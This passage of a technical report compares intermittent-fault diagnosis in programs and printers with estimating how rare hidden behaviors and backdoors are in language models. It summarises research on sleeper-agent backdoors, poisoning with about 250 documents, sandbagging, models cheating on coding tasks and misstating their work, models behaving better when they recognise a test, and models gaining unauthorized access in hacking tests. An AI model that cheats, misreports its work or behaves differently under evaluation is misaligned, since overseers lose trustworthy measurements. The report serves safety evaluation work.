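Kuhn (2010), in *Self-diagnosing Agent*, a dissertation on printers that diagnose themselves, describes such a program. If a component took part in s successful runs and f failed ones, and no run failed without it, its prior probability of being the single fault is multiplied by

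w = (s/(s + f))ˢ · (f/(s + f))ᶠ

and then normalized. This is the probability of the component's record at the value of g that fits it best.

In Kuhn's example, a run through six components, A to F, fails, but a run through only A, B and C succeeds, and so does a run through only E and F. If the fault were persistent, D would have to be the faulty component. If the fault may be intermittent, the probability that D is faulty is 4/9, and the probability for each of the others is 1/9. If seven more runs through all six components then succeed, D's probability falls to 18 percent, barely above the 16 percent for each of the others, although all six took part equally in the new runs. The new successes show that the fault is rare, which makes the two earlier successes weaker evidence against D than they seemed.

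### Several faults at once

Counting is no longer enough when two or more components may be faulty, because a failed run doesn't show which of them caused the failure. Abreu and van Gemund wrote a program called Barinel for this case. Its input is a table with one row per run, showing which components were active and whether the run passed. Under a given diagnosis, a run passes only if every active faulty component behaves correctly. The probability of a pass is therefore the product of their g values, and the probability of a failure is one minus that product. This assumes that components misbehave independently and that any single misbehavior makes the run fail.

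For each diagnosis, Barinel uses maximum likelihood estimation to look for the values of g that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It starts every g at 0.5 and adjusts the values in small steps until the probability stops rising. It then ranks the diagnoses by combining each result with the diagnosis's prior probability.

The components active in a failed run form a conflict, since at least one of them must be faulty. The diagnoses are again the hitting sets of these conflicts. A program with thousands of lines has too many hitting sets to examine them all, so Barinel starts its search with the components whose activity best matches the failures and stops when it has found 100 minimal hitting sets.

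Abreu and van Gemund illustrate the likelihood with four runs and two faulty components:

| Component 1 | Component 2 | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | fail | 1 − g₁ |
| active | active | fail | 1 − g₁g₂ |
| inactive | active | pass | g₂ |
| active | inactive | pass | g₁ |

The likelihood is the product of the last column, g₁g₂(1 − g₁)(1 − g₁g₂). They leave the maximization to the program, but it is easy to do by hand. If g₁ is below ½, raising g₂ always increases the product, so the best g₂ is 1. That leaves g₁(1 − g₁)², which has a maximum of 4/27 (about 0.148) at g₁ = 1/3. If g₁ is ½ or more, the best g₂ is 1/(2g₁), and the likelihood is (1 − g₁)/4, which is at most 1/8. The overall maximum is therefore 4/27, at g₁ = 1/3 and g₂ = 1, which means that component 2 never fails even though it is supposed to be faulty.

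The diagnosis that only component 1 is faulty has the same likelihood. Component 1 passed one of its three runs, so its best g is again 1/3. The relative probability of the two diagnoses therefore depends only on the prior. If each component has a 1 in 100 chance of being faulty, the single fault is 99 times as probable.

For any set of runs, adding a component to a diagnosis can never lower its maximum likelihood, because the program can set the new component's g to 1. Without priors or the restriction to minimal hitting sets, Barinel would have no basis for ranking a diagnosis of two faulty lines above one of two hundred.

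For a single fault, the best estimate of g is the pass rate. Abreu and van Gemund mistakenly call it the failure rate, but in their own example, where a component passes three runs and fails one, they correctly get g = 3/4.

*A New Bayesian Approach to Multiple Intermittent Fault Diagnosis*, a shorter paper on Barinel by Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund, has another small example, in which components 1 and 2 are faulty and five of six runs fail. They report that Barinel ranks the true pair first, while an earlier method ranked components 2 and 5 higher. By their own formula, however, the two pairs tie if their priors are equal. In both pairs, a g of 0 for component 2 accounts for four of the failures. The other component then accounts for the remaining failure and the one pass, which gives a likelihood of 1/4.

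### Two faults in gzip

The gzip example has more data, with 12 failures in 210 tests. The two faulty lines, 2553 and 2763, never ran in the same test. Barinel estimated g as 0.94 for line 2553 and 0.001 for line 2763. These values fit line 2553 causing one failure in the 17 tests that ran it, and line 2763 causing a failure in all 11 tests that ran it.

Earlier methods for intermittent faults used one shared g for all the components in a diagnosis. For the faulty pair, with 16 passes in 28 runs, that g was 0.57, which describes neither line well. Under this shared value, the probability of the observed results is about 5 in a billion, compared with about 1 in 45 under the two separate values.

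The shared g therefore made the wrong pair of lines about 650,000 times as probable as the true pair. The wrong lines, 2682 and 2745, were healthy but had run in 14 tests, 12 of which failed. With separate values, the true pair was nearly nine times as probable as the wrong one and ranked above all the other diagnoses that Abreu and van Gemund list. The persistent model could not rank one pair above another, because it gives every diagnosis with the same number of faults the same probability.

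### How much searching Barinel saves

Abreu and van Gemund measure the quality of a ranking by wasted effort. A developer inspects the suspects from the top of the ranking downward until all the faulty lines have turned up, and the wasted effort is the share of the program's lines inspected in vain. They tested seven small programs of 174 to 539 lines and three larger ones, activating up to five known faults at a time. A run counted as failed if its output differed from that of the correct version. These are some of the results with five faults, using the better of two shared-g methods for comparison:

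| Program | Lines | Persistent model | Shared g | Barinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| space | 9,564 | 34.3% | 9.5% | 7.4% |
| gzip | 5,680 | 10.2% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| print_tokens2 | 489 | 30.8% | 14.5% | 6.6% |
| schedule2 | 299 | 28.9% | 35.6% | 34.9% |
| tcas | 174 | 28.7% | 30.5% | 30.7% |

In the test program space, Barinel reduces the wasted effort from about 3,280 lines to about 710. Most of the improvement comes from allowing for intermittent faults, since even a single g shared by all components reduces wasted effort to 9.5 percent. Estimating g separately for each component matters more in print_tokens2, where it cuts the remaining waste by more than half. Across all programs and numbers of faults, Barinel had the best result or tied for it in 26 of 30 comparisons.

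They also ran simulations with 20 components, each active in 60 percent of runs. All the methods found the faults eventually, but needed more runs when g was high or there were more faults. With only one fault, a shared g and a separate g are the same, and Barinel had no advantage over the shared-g methods.

### Faults that always run together

Barinel did worse than the persistent model on schedule2 and tcas. In both programs, nearly every failing run includes all the faulty lines. Abreu and van Gemund explain that schedule2 in effect has a single fault spread over several lines, which suits the persistent model because that model ranks single faults first. On tcas, Barinel also did slightly worse than a shared g, which they attribute partly to noise. The two-point gap to the persistent model on tcas may be noise as well, but the six-point gap on schedule2 is less likely to be.

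The likelihood formula shows why such faults are hard to separate. If two faulty lines always run together, only the product g₁g₂ affects the probability of any run. Values of 0.5 and 0.8 fit as well as 0.4 and 1, and in the second case one line accounts for all the failures. More tests that run both lines don't help. The developer needs a test that runs one line without the other, and in a program like tcas, which has almost no branches, such a test may not exist.

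A common cause, such as a weak power supply, can also make components misbehave at the same moments. This violates the formula's assumption of independence. If two components each have a g of 0.9 and always misbehave together, runs that use both components pass 90 percent of the time, but the formula gives 81 percent.

### Printers that choose their own runs

Some of these problems can be avoided in a printer with several paper paths by choosing which components to use together. The Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) built an experimental printer with four print engines and more than 170 independently controlled modules, so a sheet could take many routes. Each sheet is a run, the modules on its route are the active components, and the run succeeds if the sheet comes out undamaged. The product formula suits this machine because no later module can repair a torn sheet, whereas a later gate in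 a digital circuit may hide an error.

Kuhn keeps separate counts for each movement a module can make, because a module may fail at one movement and do the others reliably. A three-way module has six movements. According to Kuhn, experiments with printers showed that most machines have several rare intermittent faults at once.

The printer runs almost continuously, so storing the full history of every sheet would be impractical. A patent application by De Kleer, Kuhn and colleagues (2010), *Methods and Systems for Continously Estimating Persistent and Intermittent Failure Probabilities*, reduces the history to a set of counters. The probability of many successful runs is a product in which each faulty module's g appears once for every successful sheet it handled, so one counter of successes per module is enough, whatever routes the sheets took. The probability of a failure is one minus a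 product, which can't be separated into one factor per module. The program therefore needs another counter for each distinct set of modules on a spoiled sheet's route. There will be few such sets if failures are rare.

They also describe multiplying every count by a factor below 1 after each update, so that old evidence gradually loses influence. This allows g to change as a part wears, which the stationarity assumption rules out. But it makes the rates of rare faults hard to estimate. With a factor of 0.999, the counts reflect roughly the last 1,000 sheets, so a fault that spoils one sheet in 1,000 would show up in them about once, which is too little to estimate its rate with any precision.

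Another difficulty is that the number of possible diagnoses doubles with every movement added. Kuhn's program starts with single faults and considers multiple faults only when the observations require it. In simulations with ten movements, each with a 5 percent chance of being faulty, this took less than 1 percent of the computation of a full update and was just as accurate. When the chance was 90 percent, it misjudged about five of the ten movements on average, compared with about one for the full update. The shortcut is therefore suitable for machines in which most movements work properly.

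Kuhn also has the printer choose informative routes for ordinary print jobs, an approach called pervasive diagnosis. If modules A and B have usually handled the same sheets, the printer can send some through A but not B, which is the kind of test that tcas lacks. Kuhn compared pervasive diagnosis with passively watching normal production and with stopping production to run tests, using faults that appeared on every use, one use in 10 and one use in 100. Pervasive diagnosis had the lowest rate of lost production.

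### Faults that need two components

Some failures occur only when two particular components handle the same object. Kuhn, de Kleer and Liu, in *Online Model-based Diagnosis for Multiple, Intermittent and Interaction Faults*, call these interaction faults. In their candy factory example, one machine leaves a tiny rip in the wrapper that no customer would mind. A later machine has a small protrusion that sometimes catches on the rip and destroys the candy bar. Either machine works well without the other, and repairing either one solves the problem.

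An interaction fault can look like an intermittent one. Suppose a sheet fails on a route through A and B, another succeeds through B and C, and a third succeeds through A alone. If every fault were persistent and belonged to a single component, the second sheet would clear B and the third would clear A, so neither would explain the first failure. Either A or B is intermittently faulty, or the two interact. If the first route fails every time it is repeated, while A and B still succeed separately, an interaction is the better explanation.

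Their program first assumes one persistent fault and no interactions, and drops these assumptions only when the observations contradict them. Allowing interactions from the start would take a great deal of computation, because any set of components might interact and a machine might have several such faults. Three components form 7 sets, counting single components, which gives 128 possible diagnoses. Five components form 31 sets, which gives more than two billion.

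Counting successes for one component at a time is misleading here. If 30 percent of the sheets that pass through A also pass through B, and all of those fail, A seems to have a g of 0.7. That number depends on how the printer routes sheets and will change when the routes do, just as the shorted adder's apparent g changed with the tests.

### Methods that do without g

Another approach combines several failures by logic alone. Ignatiev, Morgado and colleagues developed such a method in *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations*, for software and hardware tests that produce many failures at once. Their example is c17, the small benchmark circuit, with gate z2 stuck at 0. Three tests fail. A single fault in z2 or z3 could explain the first failure, one in z2, z3, z4 or o2 the second, and one in z2, z4 or o2 the third. Only z2 can explain all three by itself.

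Ignatiev and colleagues assume each component's health stays fixed across the tests. Although their example has a persistent fault, this way of combining failures also works for intermittent faults, as in the program by Kalech and colleagues. Three failures are enough here because the program is given what each gate should compute, whereas Barinel is given only which lines ran.

But their method uses only failing tests and does not rank the diagnoses by probability. In gzip, the two lines that are actually faulty can together explain all 12 failures, but so can line 1347 alone, so anyone who preferred the fewest faults would choose that line. Barinel assigns it a very low probability because 189 of the 201 tests that ran it passed. When a fault rarely causes a failure, most of the evidence may be in the passing runs.

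Neither method uses the timing of failures, which can also show that a fault is intermittent. Ricks and Mengshoel (2010), in *Diagnosing Intermittent and Persistent Faults using Static Bayesian Networks*, tested a program on data from an electrical power system at NASA. The program treats a new fault as persistent, then counts how often the symptom disappears and returns. If the faulty and normal periods stay within set limits for enough cycles in a row, it reclassifies the fault as intermittent. This uses the bursts that a single average g hides. The engineers set the limits by hand to match the faults they expect. They report that the limits can be quite loose, but a fault that comes and goes too irregularly would never complete the required cycles.

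## How a rarely triggered behavior in a network differs from an intermittent fault

Abreu and van Gemund treated the faults in deterministic programs as intermittent because their records left out the values that determined when a line would fail. A network with a backdoor can be treated the same way. If a developer records only whether each answer was acceptable, the record will show a long run of good answers with an occasional bad one, much like the log of a printer with a worn roller. De Kleer was writing about circuits and printers, and the backdoor studies described below do not start from fault diagnosis, so the comparison is this report's inference, not a finding of either field.

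The older theory's method of computing conflicts clearly does not carry over to networks, which have no designed components. Nobody specified what a network's activations should be for a given input, so there is no system description for a bad answer to contradict. The theory's probabilities seem more likely to carry over. For a network, p can stand for the probability that it has a certain hidden behavior, and 1 − g for the probability that the behavior shows on a given query.

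### Two ways for a behavior to be rare

A backdoor is a case of what de Kleer calls apparent intermittency. If it fires every time its trigger is present, it looks random only to someone who doesn't know the trigger. In the shorted adder, the trigger is the carry-in. The Alignment Research Center's essay *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* treats backdoors as a simple setting in which "two qualitatively different mechanisms" drive a model's behavior, one on ordinary inputs and the other when the trigger appears.

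Language models can also be random in a more ordinary sense. At each step of an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and a random draw selects one, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. If a dangerous answer to a particular prompt has a probability of 1 in 10,000, no one can predict from the prompt which attempt will produce it. This unpredictability is the counterpart of de Kleer's second kind of intermittency. The match is imperfect because the randomness comes from the draw, not the network, and disappears if the software always picks the most probable option.

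The two kinds of rarity require different tests. If a tester repeats the dangerous prompt 30,000 times, the bad answer has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once. To find a backdoor, the tester has to vary the prompt, because repeating one that lacks the trigger a million times would reveal nothing about the backdoor, just as a technician learns nothing about the short by testing the adder a million times with the carry-in at 1.

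Many real behaviors mix the two. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small language model that answered in German when the name Michael appeared in a prompt. It did so for 72 percent of the prompts with that name and for none of the others. If r is the trigger rate and s is the probability that the behavior appears once the trigger is present, then

1 − g = r · s.

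If one user in 1,000 mentioned Michael, r · s would be 0.00072 and g would be 0.99928. Even the 72 percent may make the behavior look more random than it is, because it is an average over ten questions, and the model may have answered about seven of them in German every time and the others never.

### How hidden behaviors get into a network and whether they stay

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a backdoor can survive attempts to train it away. They planted backdoors in language models and then applied the standard safety training of the time. According to Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, the backdoors survived training on good examples, training on human feedback and adversarial training, in which trainers search for inputs that cause bad behavior and penalize it. Adversarial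 training can also make a backdoor harder to find, because the model may learn to respond only to the exact trigger. Further training removed the behavior in some replications with other models, but in others it stayed or came back.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training themselves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how much an outsider could do by adding documents to the training text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. In models of every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a trigger phrase produce gibberish, while answers without the phrase stayed normal. A hundred documents were not enough. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

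This matters for the value of p, because a backdoor may not become less likely as training sets grow. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor hardly changed. A larger training set also gives an outsider more places to insert poisoned documents. However, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They did not test whether one would survive the safety training that developers normally apply afterwards, and they call the existing evidence on this inconclusive.

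Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues produced their German-speaking model from 5,000 poisoned examples, which were lists of numbers with no German in them. When trained on these alone, the model never answered in German. The 72 percent appeared only after they added 100,000 clean lists. They saw a similar effect in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The poisoned images showed digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. They first trained the network on these and on correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. It then mistook 9.8 percent of new, patched images of those four digits for a 7. When they added clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 percent.

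Clarke and colleagues' explanation resembles the problem of finding a fault among lines of code that always run together. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so either could account for the unusual behavior, and a network trained on these examples alone tends to link it to the task. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger, so adding them leads the network to link the behavior to the trigger, much as running one suspect line without the other helps a debugger locate a fault. An auditor who examined only the poisoned examples, or even trained a trial model on them, could wrongly conclude that they were harmless. Clarke and colleagues tested only the digit classifier and two small pretrained language models, so it is unclear how often this happens in large language models.

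### What a run of clean tests can prove

Suppose that a developer draws n prompts independently from the queries that users really send, and the network handles all of them well. If a bad behavior shows on a fraction r of queries, the probability of n clean results is (1 − r)ⁿ. This is the same calculation as gⁿ for the worn roller. Setting it to 5 percent gives

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

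If the true rate of bad answers were higher than 3/n, a series of n tests would come out entirely clean less than one time in 20. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound on the rate. After a million clean tests the bound is 3 in a million, so a popular model that answers a billion queries could still give 3,000 bad answers.

The bound limits how often the behavior appears but gives no probability that it exists. For that, the developer needs a prior. If p is the prior probability of a backdoor with a known trigger rate r that always fires when triggered, Bayes' rule gives

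p(backdoor | n clean tests) = p(1 − r)ⁿ / (p(1 − r)ⁿ + 1 − p).

Backdoors have no repair records from which to estimate a prior, so the 1 percent in this table is only an illustration.

| Trigger rate | After 1,000 clean tests | After 1 million | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.999% | 0.37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.000% | 0.999% | 0.37% |

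A thousand tests are quite informative about a trigger that appears once in 1,000 queries, but a million tests barely change the probability of a backdoor whose trigger appears once in a billion. If the trigger appears in a fraction r of queries, lowering the probability of a backdoor from 1 percent to 0.01 percent takes about 4.6/r clean tests, as many as it took to clear one of two buffers with a 1 percent risk of error.

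Nobody knows r. Suppose the 1 percent probability of a backdoor is split evenly among the three rates in the table. After a million clean tests, the total falls to 0.46 percent, and the rarest trigger accounts for 73 percent of that. In Kuhn's printer example, additional successes were likewise partly evidence that the fault was rare. Clean tests rule out the backdoors that testing could have found, so those that remain possible are mostly ones that more testing of the same kind won't find either.

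This arithmetic also assumes that someone notices every bad answer, which corresponds to de Kleer's assumption that measurements are free of error. Some failures are harder to notice than gibberish. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) tested whether Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 would cheat on programming tasks. An automatic grader flagged a few runs. Peralice at first thought the flags were mistakes, because the model's account of its work sounded honest, but then found that the numbers in that account differed from those in the code. If graders catch only half of all failures, the upper bound doubles to 6/n.

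### Before and after the first failure

De Kleer's method starts from an observed failure, but an auditor often hasn't observed one. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, the auditor usually receives a finished model and has to certify it without knowing the trigger or the behavior it causes. As with the printer that has never jammed, when a suspected backdoor becomes less probable, nearly all the probability it loses goes to the hypothesis that the model has no backdoor.

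An auditor also has to consider behaviors other than backdoors. Haselhorst and colleagues include sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities, and censorship that appears only on certain political topics, neither of which an auditor will find by looking for gibberish.

Once someone has caught a failure, though, a network is much easier to investigate than a printer. The weights haven't changed, so with random sampling turned off, the same prompt will produce the same bad answer every time. The auditor can then delete parts of the prompt to find what triggers it. If the trigger is a single word in a 1,000-word prompt, repeatedly halving the remaining text finds it in about ten runs. By contrast, a technician with two suspect buffers and a g of 0.9 may need 44 readings to choose between them.

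Some triggers have more than one part. One backdoor that Haselhorst and colleagues built for their tests requires both a claim to work for the federal government and a request for a position on policy. Either part is harmless without the other, like the two machines in the candy factory, so if the prompt were cut between the two parts, neither half would trigger the behavior.

ARC makes a similar distinction between recognizing a triggered input when it arrives and finding a backdoor in a model "at rest", before anyone has used the trigger. ARC expects the first task to be "radically easier". This is a judgment rather than an experimental result, but it fits how much the search shrinks after the first failure. The auditor no longer has to search an enormous range of possible prompts, because the trigger is somewhere in a prompt they already have.

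### Prompts that the tests leave out

The 3/n bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the test prompts. If triggers are 100 times as common among real users as among the tests, a million clean tests are consistent with up to 300,000 bad answers in a billion queries, rather than 3,000. If the test distribution contains no prompts of the kind that triggers the behavior, the tests set no limit on how often users will encounter it. The technician who tested the adder with the carry-in at 0 made the same mistake, because those tests could never have exposed a fault in X1.

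The measured rate of a rare behavior can depend heavily on the choice of distribution, as incidents at Anthropic show. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed that a model could have reached the internet, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds found all four cases and no others as serious, a rate of about 1 in 120 million.

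The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,000, although they describe nearly the same events. Most of the 481 million transcripts could not have contained such an incident because the model had no internet connection. Those runs are not evidence of good behavior and should not be counted in n, just as a correct reading is not evidence that a suspect gate works if the gate could not have affected the reading.

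A person may also choose the trigger in a network, whereas a worn roller slips on whatever sheet comes along. Whoever plants a backdoor knows the trigger and can send it at any time. The trigger might appear in one in a billion ordinary queries but in every query from the attacker. A bound on the trigger rate from ordinary prompts therefore covers only accidental triggering. Testers also can't count on exposing the behavior with phrases similar to the trigger, which rarely produced the bad behavior in the models of Souly and colleagues.

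De Kleer's assumption that components have no memory holds for a network between conversations, because the weights keep nothing from one to the next. It fails within a conversation, where everything that has already happened is part of the input. When a model works on a task for hours, the input becomes very long and the trigger could be something that happened near the start, a case that tests with short prompts do not cover.

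Stationarity also holds only in part. Weights do not wear out as a roller does, so a network's response to a given prompt stays the same for as long as the weights do. But users change what they ask, and developers keep training their models. The results of Clarke and colleagues suggest that even harmless additions to the training data can make a backdoor appear. So a clean test record applies only to one version of a model and one population of users.

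### Tests that a model can recognize

A printer roller slips as often on the test bench as in the office, as long as the paper and humidity are the same. A language model, however, may respond to signs that it is being tested, because those signs are part of its input. In a pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

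A model may consider that it is being tested without changing its behavior. But suppose, as a pessimistic case, that a model has a bad behavior that appears only when it does not consider this possibility. Then only 4 percent of such tests could reveal the behavior. A million clean tests would count as 40,000, and the upper bound on the behavior's rate would rise from 3 to 75 in a million. If the behavior were instead suppressed by some clue that every test contains, no number of tests would reveal it.

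There is some evidence that a model can behave differently when told it is being tested. In one of the tasks peralice used, which tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behavior, it cheated in 7 percent. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. These results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative, but they suggest that an openly labeled test could understate the rate of cheating by a factor of about five.

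cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a larger set of data from Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2. The auditors used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43 percent of the transcripts, these readings connected awareness of a test to a specific choice that the model made. But as cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved otherwise. The 43 percent therefore shows that the tests were often unrepresentative, but gives no way to correct for it.

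De Kleer's assumption that measuring does not change the system therefore only partly holds for a network. A developer can read a network's activations without changing them, but a test prompt may change how the network behaves.

### Many runs with one cause

The 3/n bound also holds only if the tests are independent, and test sets often consist of variations on a limited number of templates. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 templates and makes 1,000 versions of each by changing names and numbers. If a trigger depends only on the template, these million prompts amount to 1,000 independent tests. The upper bound is then 3 in 1,000, which would allow 3 million bad answers in a billion queries. Running every prompt several times would help expose rare random answers but not triggers.

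Failures can cluster for the same reason. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that the same outside partner had built, with the same kind of mistaken connection to the internet, so they are better understood as one cause that appeared four times than as four independent failures. The bursts in computer hardware raise a similar difficulty, and the remedy for those was to take readings soon after the failure. For a network, the remedy is to look for other runs under the same conditions, however long ago they took place.

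Clustering is even stronger across copies of a model. A manufacturer's printers wear at different rates, so a bad roller in one office is little evidence about the roller in another. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so if one has a backdoor, they all do, and a person who knows the trigger can set off all of them on the same day. A rate of 3 in a million is an average over queries and doesn't reflect this risk.

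### Reading the activations

In one respect, networks are far easier to examine than de Kleer's circuits. His technician can observe only one variable at a time, while anyone who has a network's weights can record every activation at every step. They can also do this later for an old prompt if the software saved the random draws.

There is no standard for judging these readings. The technician knows that A1 should output 0 when its inputs are 0, but nobody knows what an activation should be. An investigator can only compare it with something else, such as the same network's activations on ordinary prompts or those of a different network. Haselhorst and colleagues compared a suspect model's activations with those of a different network and found that the suspect model's often stood out on prompts that were merely close to the trigger.

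The 3/n bound and the table of probabilities count every acceptable answer equally because they use only the output. If the activations behind an acceptable answer can show that the prompt came close to a trigger, some clean tests contain much more evidence than their outputs alone.

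## Estimating the probability of behaviors too rare to sample

If a million tests produce no bad answers, the 3/n bound is three in a million, whether the true rate is one in a billion or one in a trillion. Several newer methods can tell such rates apart with far fewer tests than counting would need. They test the most informative cases more often, or use the network's internal activations as well as its answers.

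### A stated input and a stated output

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, named the problem low probability estimation. It starts with a model M, a distribution D that supplies the inputs x, and a property C that equals 1 if an output has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x from D,

when this probability is too small to measure by ordinary sampling.

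Wu and Hilton of ARC studied three small language models with one, two and four layers, or stages of computation. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Their models always output the token with the highest logit, so all the randomness came from the input. They defined eight input distributions, such as strings of English words or of hexadecimal digits, in which each token is independent of the others. They estimated the probability that a model would output one particular token on inputs from these distributions.

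The prompts were mostly gibberish and the outputs harmless, but this made it possible to check the estimates. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities. They then chose up to 256 target tokens for each model and distribution, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model roughly 65,000 times, and ordinary sampling with that many runs would usually return an estimate of 0.

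### Importance sampling

One remedy is to draw the inputs from another distribution, under which the behavior is more common, and then correct for the change. If p(x) is the probability of an input under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the new one, then

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] = average over x from q of (p(x)/q(x)) · C(M(x)).

This is importance sampling. It works for any q that gives some probability to every input that causes the behavior.

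Suppose that a model misbehaves only if a prompt contains two particular words, and that each word appears independently in one prompt in 1,000, so the true rate is one in a million. A tester writes 100 prompts in which each word appears independently half the time. About 25 of them contain both words and trigger the behavior. Each of these has a weight of (1/1,000)²/(1/2)², or 4 in a million, so the estimate is 25 × 0.000004/100, which is one in a million. The estimate has a standard error of about 17 percent because the count varies by chance. With 100 ordinary prompts, the tester would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing the behavior even once.

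But the tester had to know which words to make more common. Suppose a third word, found in one prompt in 100,000, also triggers the behavior on its own, and the tester leaves its frequency unchanged. The true rate is now 11 in a million. In 999 out of 1,000 such experiments, the third word never appears and the estimate stays near one in a million. In the other, it appears and the estimate can be as high as 4 percent. Importance sampling is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions is correct, but here almost every estimate is about one-eleventh of the true rate.

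Wu and Hilton's two versions search for a good q automatically, using gradients to measure how much a small change to the input would raise the target token's logit. One version adjusts the frequency of tokens at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time and favoring prompts that give the target a high logit, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. The position-by-position version did better on the one-layer model and the random walk did better on the four-layer model, which Wu and Hilton think is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

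Both versions still have to find inputs that produce the behavior, as an attacker would. Wu and Hilton describe a case where finding such an input is impractical even though the probability is easy to estimate. The hash function SHA-256 scrambles any input into a string of 256 binary digits. Nobody has a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen string, but the outputs behave like random numbers, so each string has a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

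### Extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate probabilities without finding any input that produces the behavior. Their main method of this kind, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's last activations before the logits on about 65,000 ordinary inputs. It splits each set of activations into two parts, one along a direction that matters especially for the target token and one containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations. The estimate is the share of these sets for which the target token would have the highest logit.

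For example, suppose the target wins only if both parts are unusually large, and each is that large on one input in 10,000. The sample will contain six or seven large values of each part, probably never on the same input. Pairing every sampled value of one part with every sampled value of the other produces about 43 winning pairs out of 4.3 billion, for an estimate of one in 100 million.

That is correct if the two parts are independent. If the second part is large on one in 100 of the inputs where the first is large, the true probability is one in a million and the estimate is 100 times too low. Multiplying the g values of two components that tend to misbehave together causes the same error.

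To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton used a loss of R − ln(R) − 1, where R is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. These are the averages over the eight distributions:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
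| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, by position | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best on all three models. QLD improved when Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, but its loss leveled off above that of importance sampling, which suggests that the independence assumption was the main source of error. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, was barely better than a constant guess.

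They remain interested in methods like QLD partly because a developer could train a model to lower its estimated probability of bad behavior. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training. With an estimate based on activations, it might reduce behaviors that no search has found.

### Splitting a rare event into commoner ones

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied another technique, multilevel splitting, to the same models and inputs. It needs a score that rises as the event gets closer. Theirs is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the event happens when the score reaches 0. They place a series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K on the way to 0 and use the identity

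Pr(s ≥ L_K) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) · Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · Pr(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_K₋₁).

For instance, six steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, can reach an event with a probability of one in a million. The method starts with 1,000 random cases and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest of those scores sets the first level. The method copies the kept cases until there are 1,000 again, then changes each copy at random, rejecting any change that takes it below the level already reached. About 100 of the new cases will pass the next level. After six rounds the estimate is 0.1⁶.

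This takes 6,000 cases, not counting the work of changing the copies. If the copies become effectively independent, the estimate has a standard error of about 23 percent. Ordinary sampling would need about 18.5 million cases to be as precise.

Splitting is harder to apply to prompts because text is discrete, and replacing one word can change the score abruptly. Parulekar and Liu found that the importance samplers also had trouble searching over prompts. For the rarest targets, the samplers often found no prompt that produced the token, so they returned an estimate of 0.

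Parulekar and Liu therefore split on activations, which can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Their program uses 2,000 sets of activations and keeps the top 40 percent at each level, so it takes about 15 levels to reach a probability of one in a million and about 23 to reach one in a billion. Once the activations are recorded, each estimate takes 300 to 400 times as long as one from QLD.

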